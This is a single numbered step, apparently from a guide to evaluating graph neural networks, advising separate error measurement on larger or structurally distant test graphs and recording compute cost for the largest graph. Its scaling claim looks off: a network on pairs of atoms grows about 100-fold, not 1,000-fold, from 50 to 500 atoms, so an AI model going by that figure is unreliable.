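6. Measure the error separately on test graphs that are larger than the training graphs or structurally far from them. The eigenvector experiments found the greatest harm on larger graphs, which an average over familiar ones can hide. Record the time and memory for the largest graph too, because a network on pairs of atoms that fits a 50-atom molecule easily needs 1,000 times as many messages per layer for one with 500 atoms.
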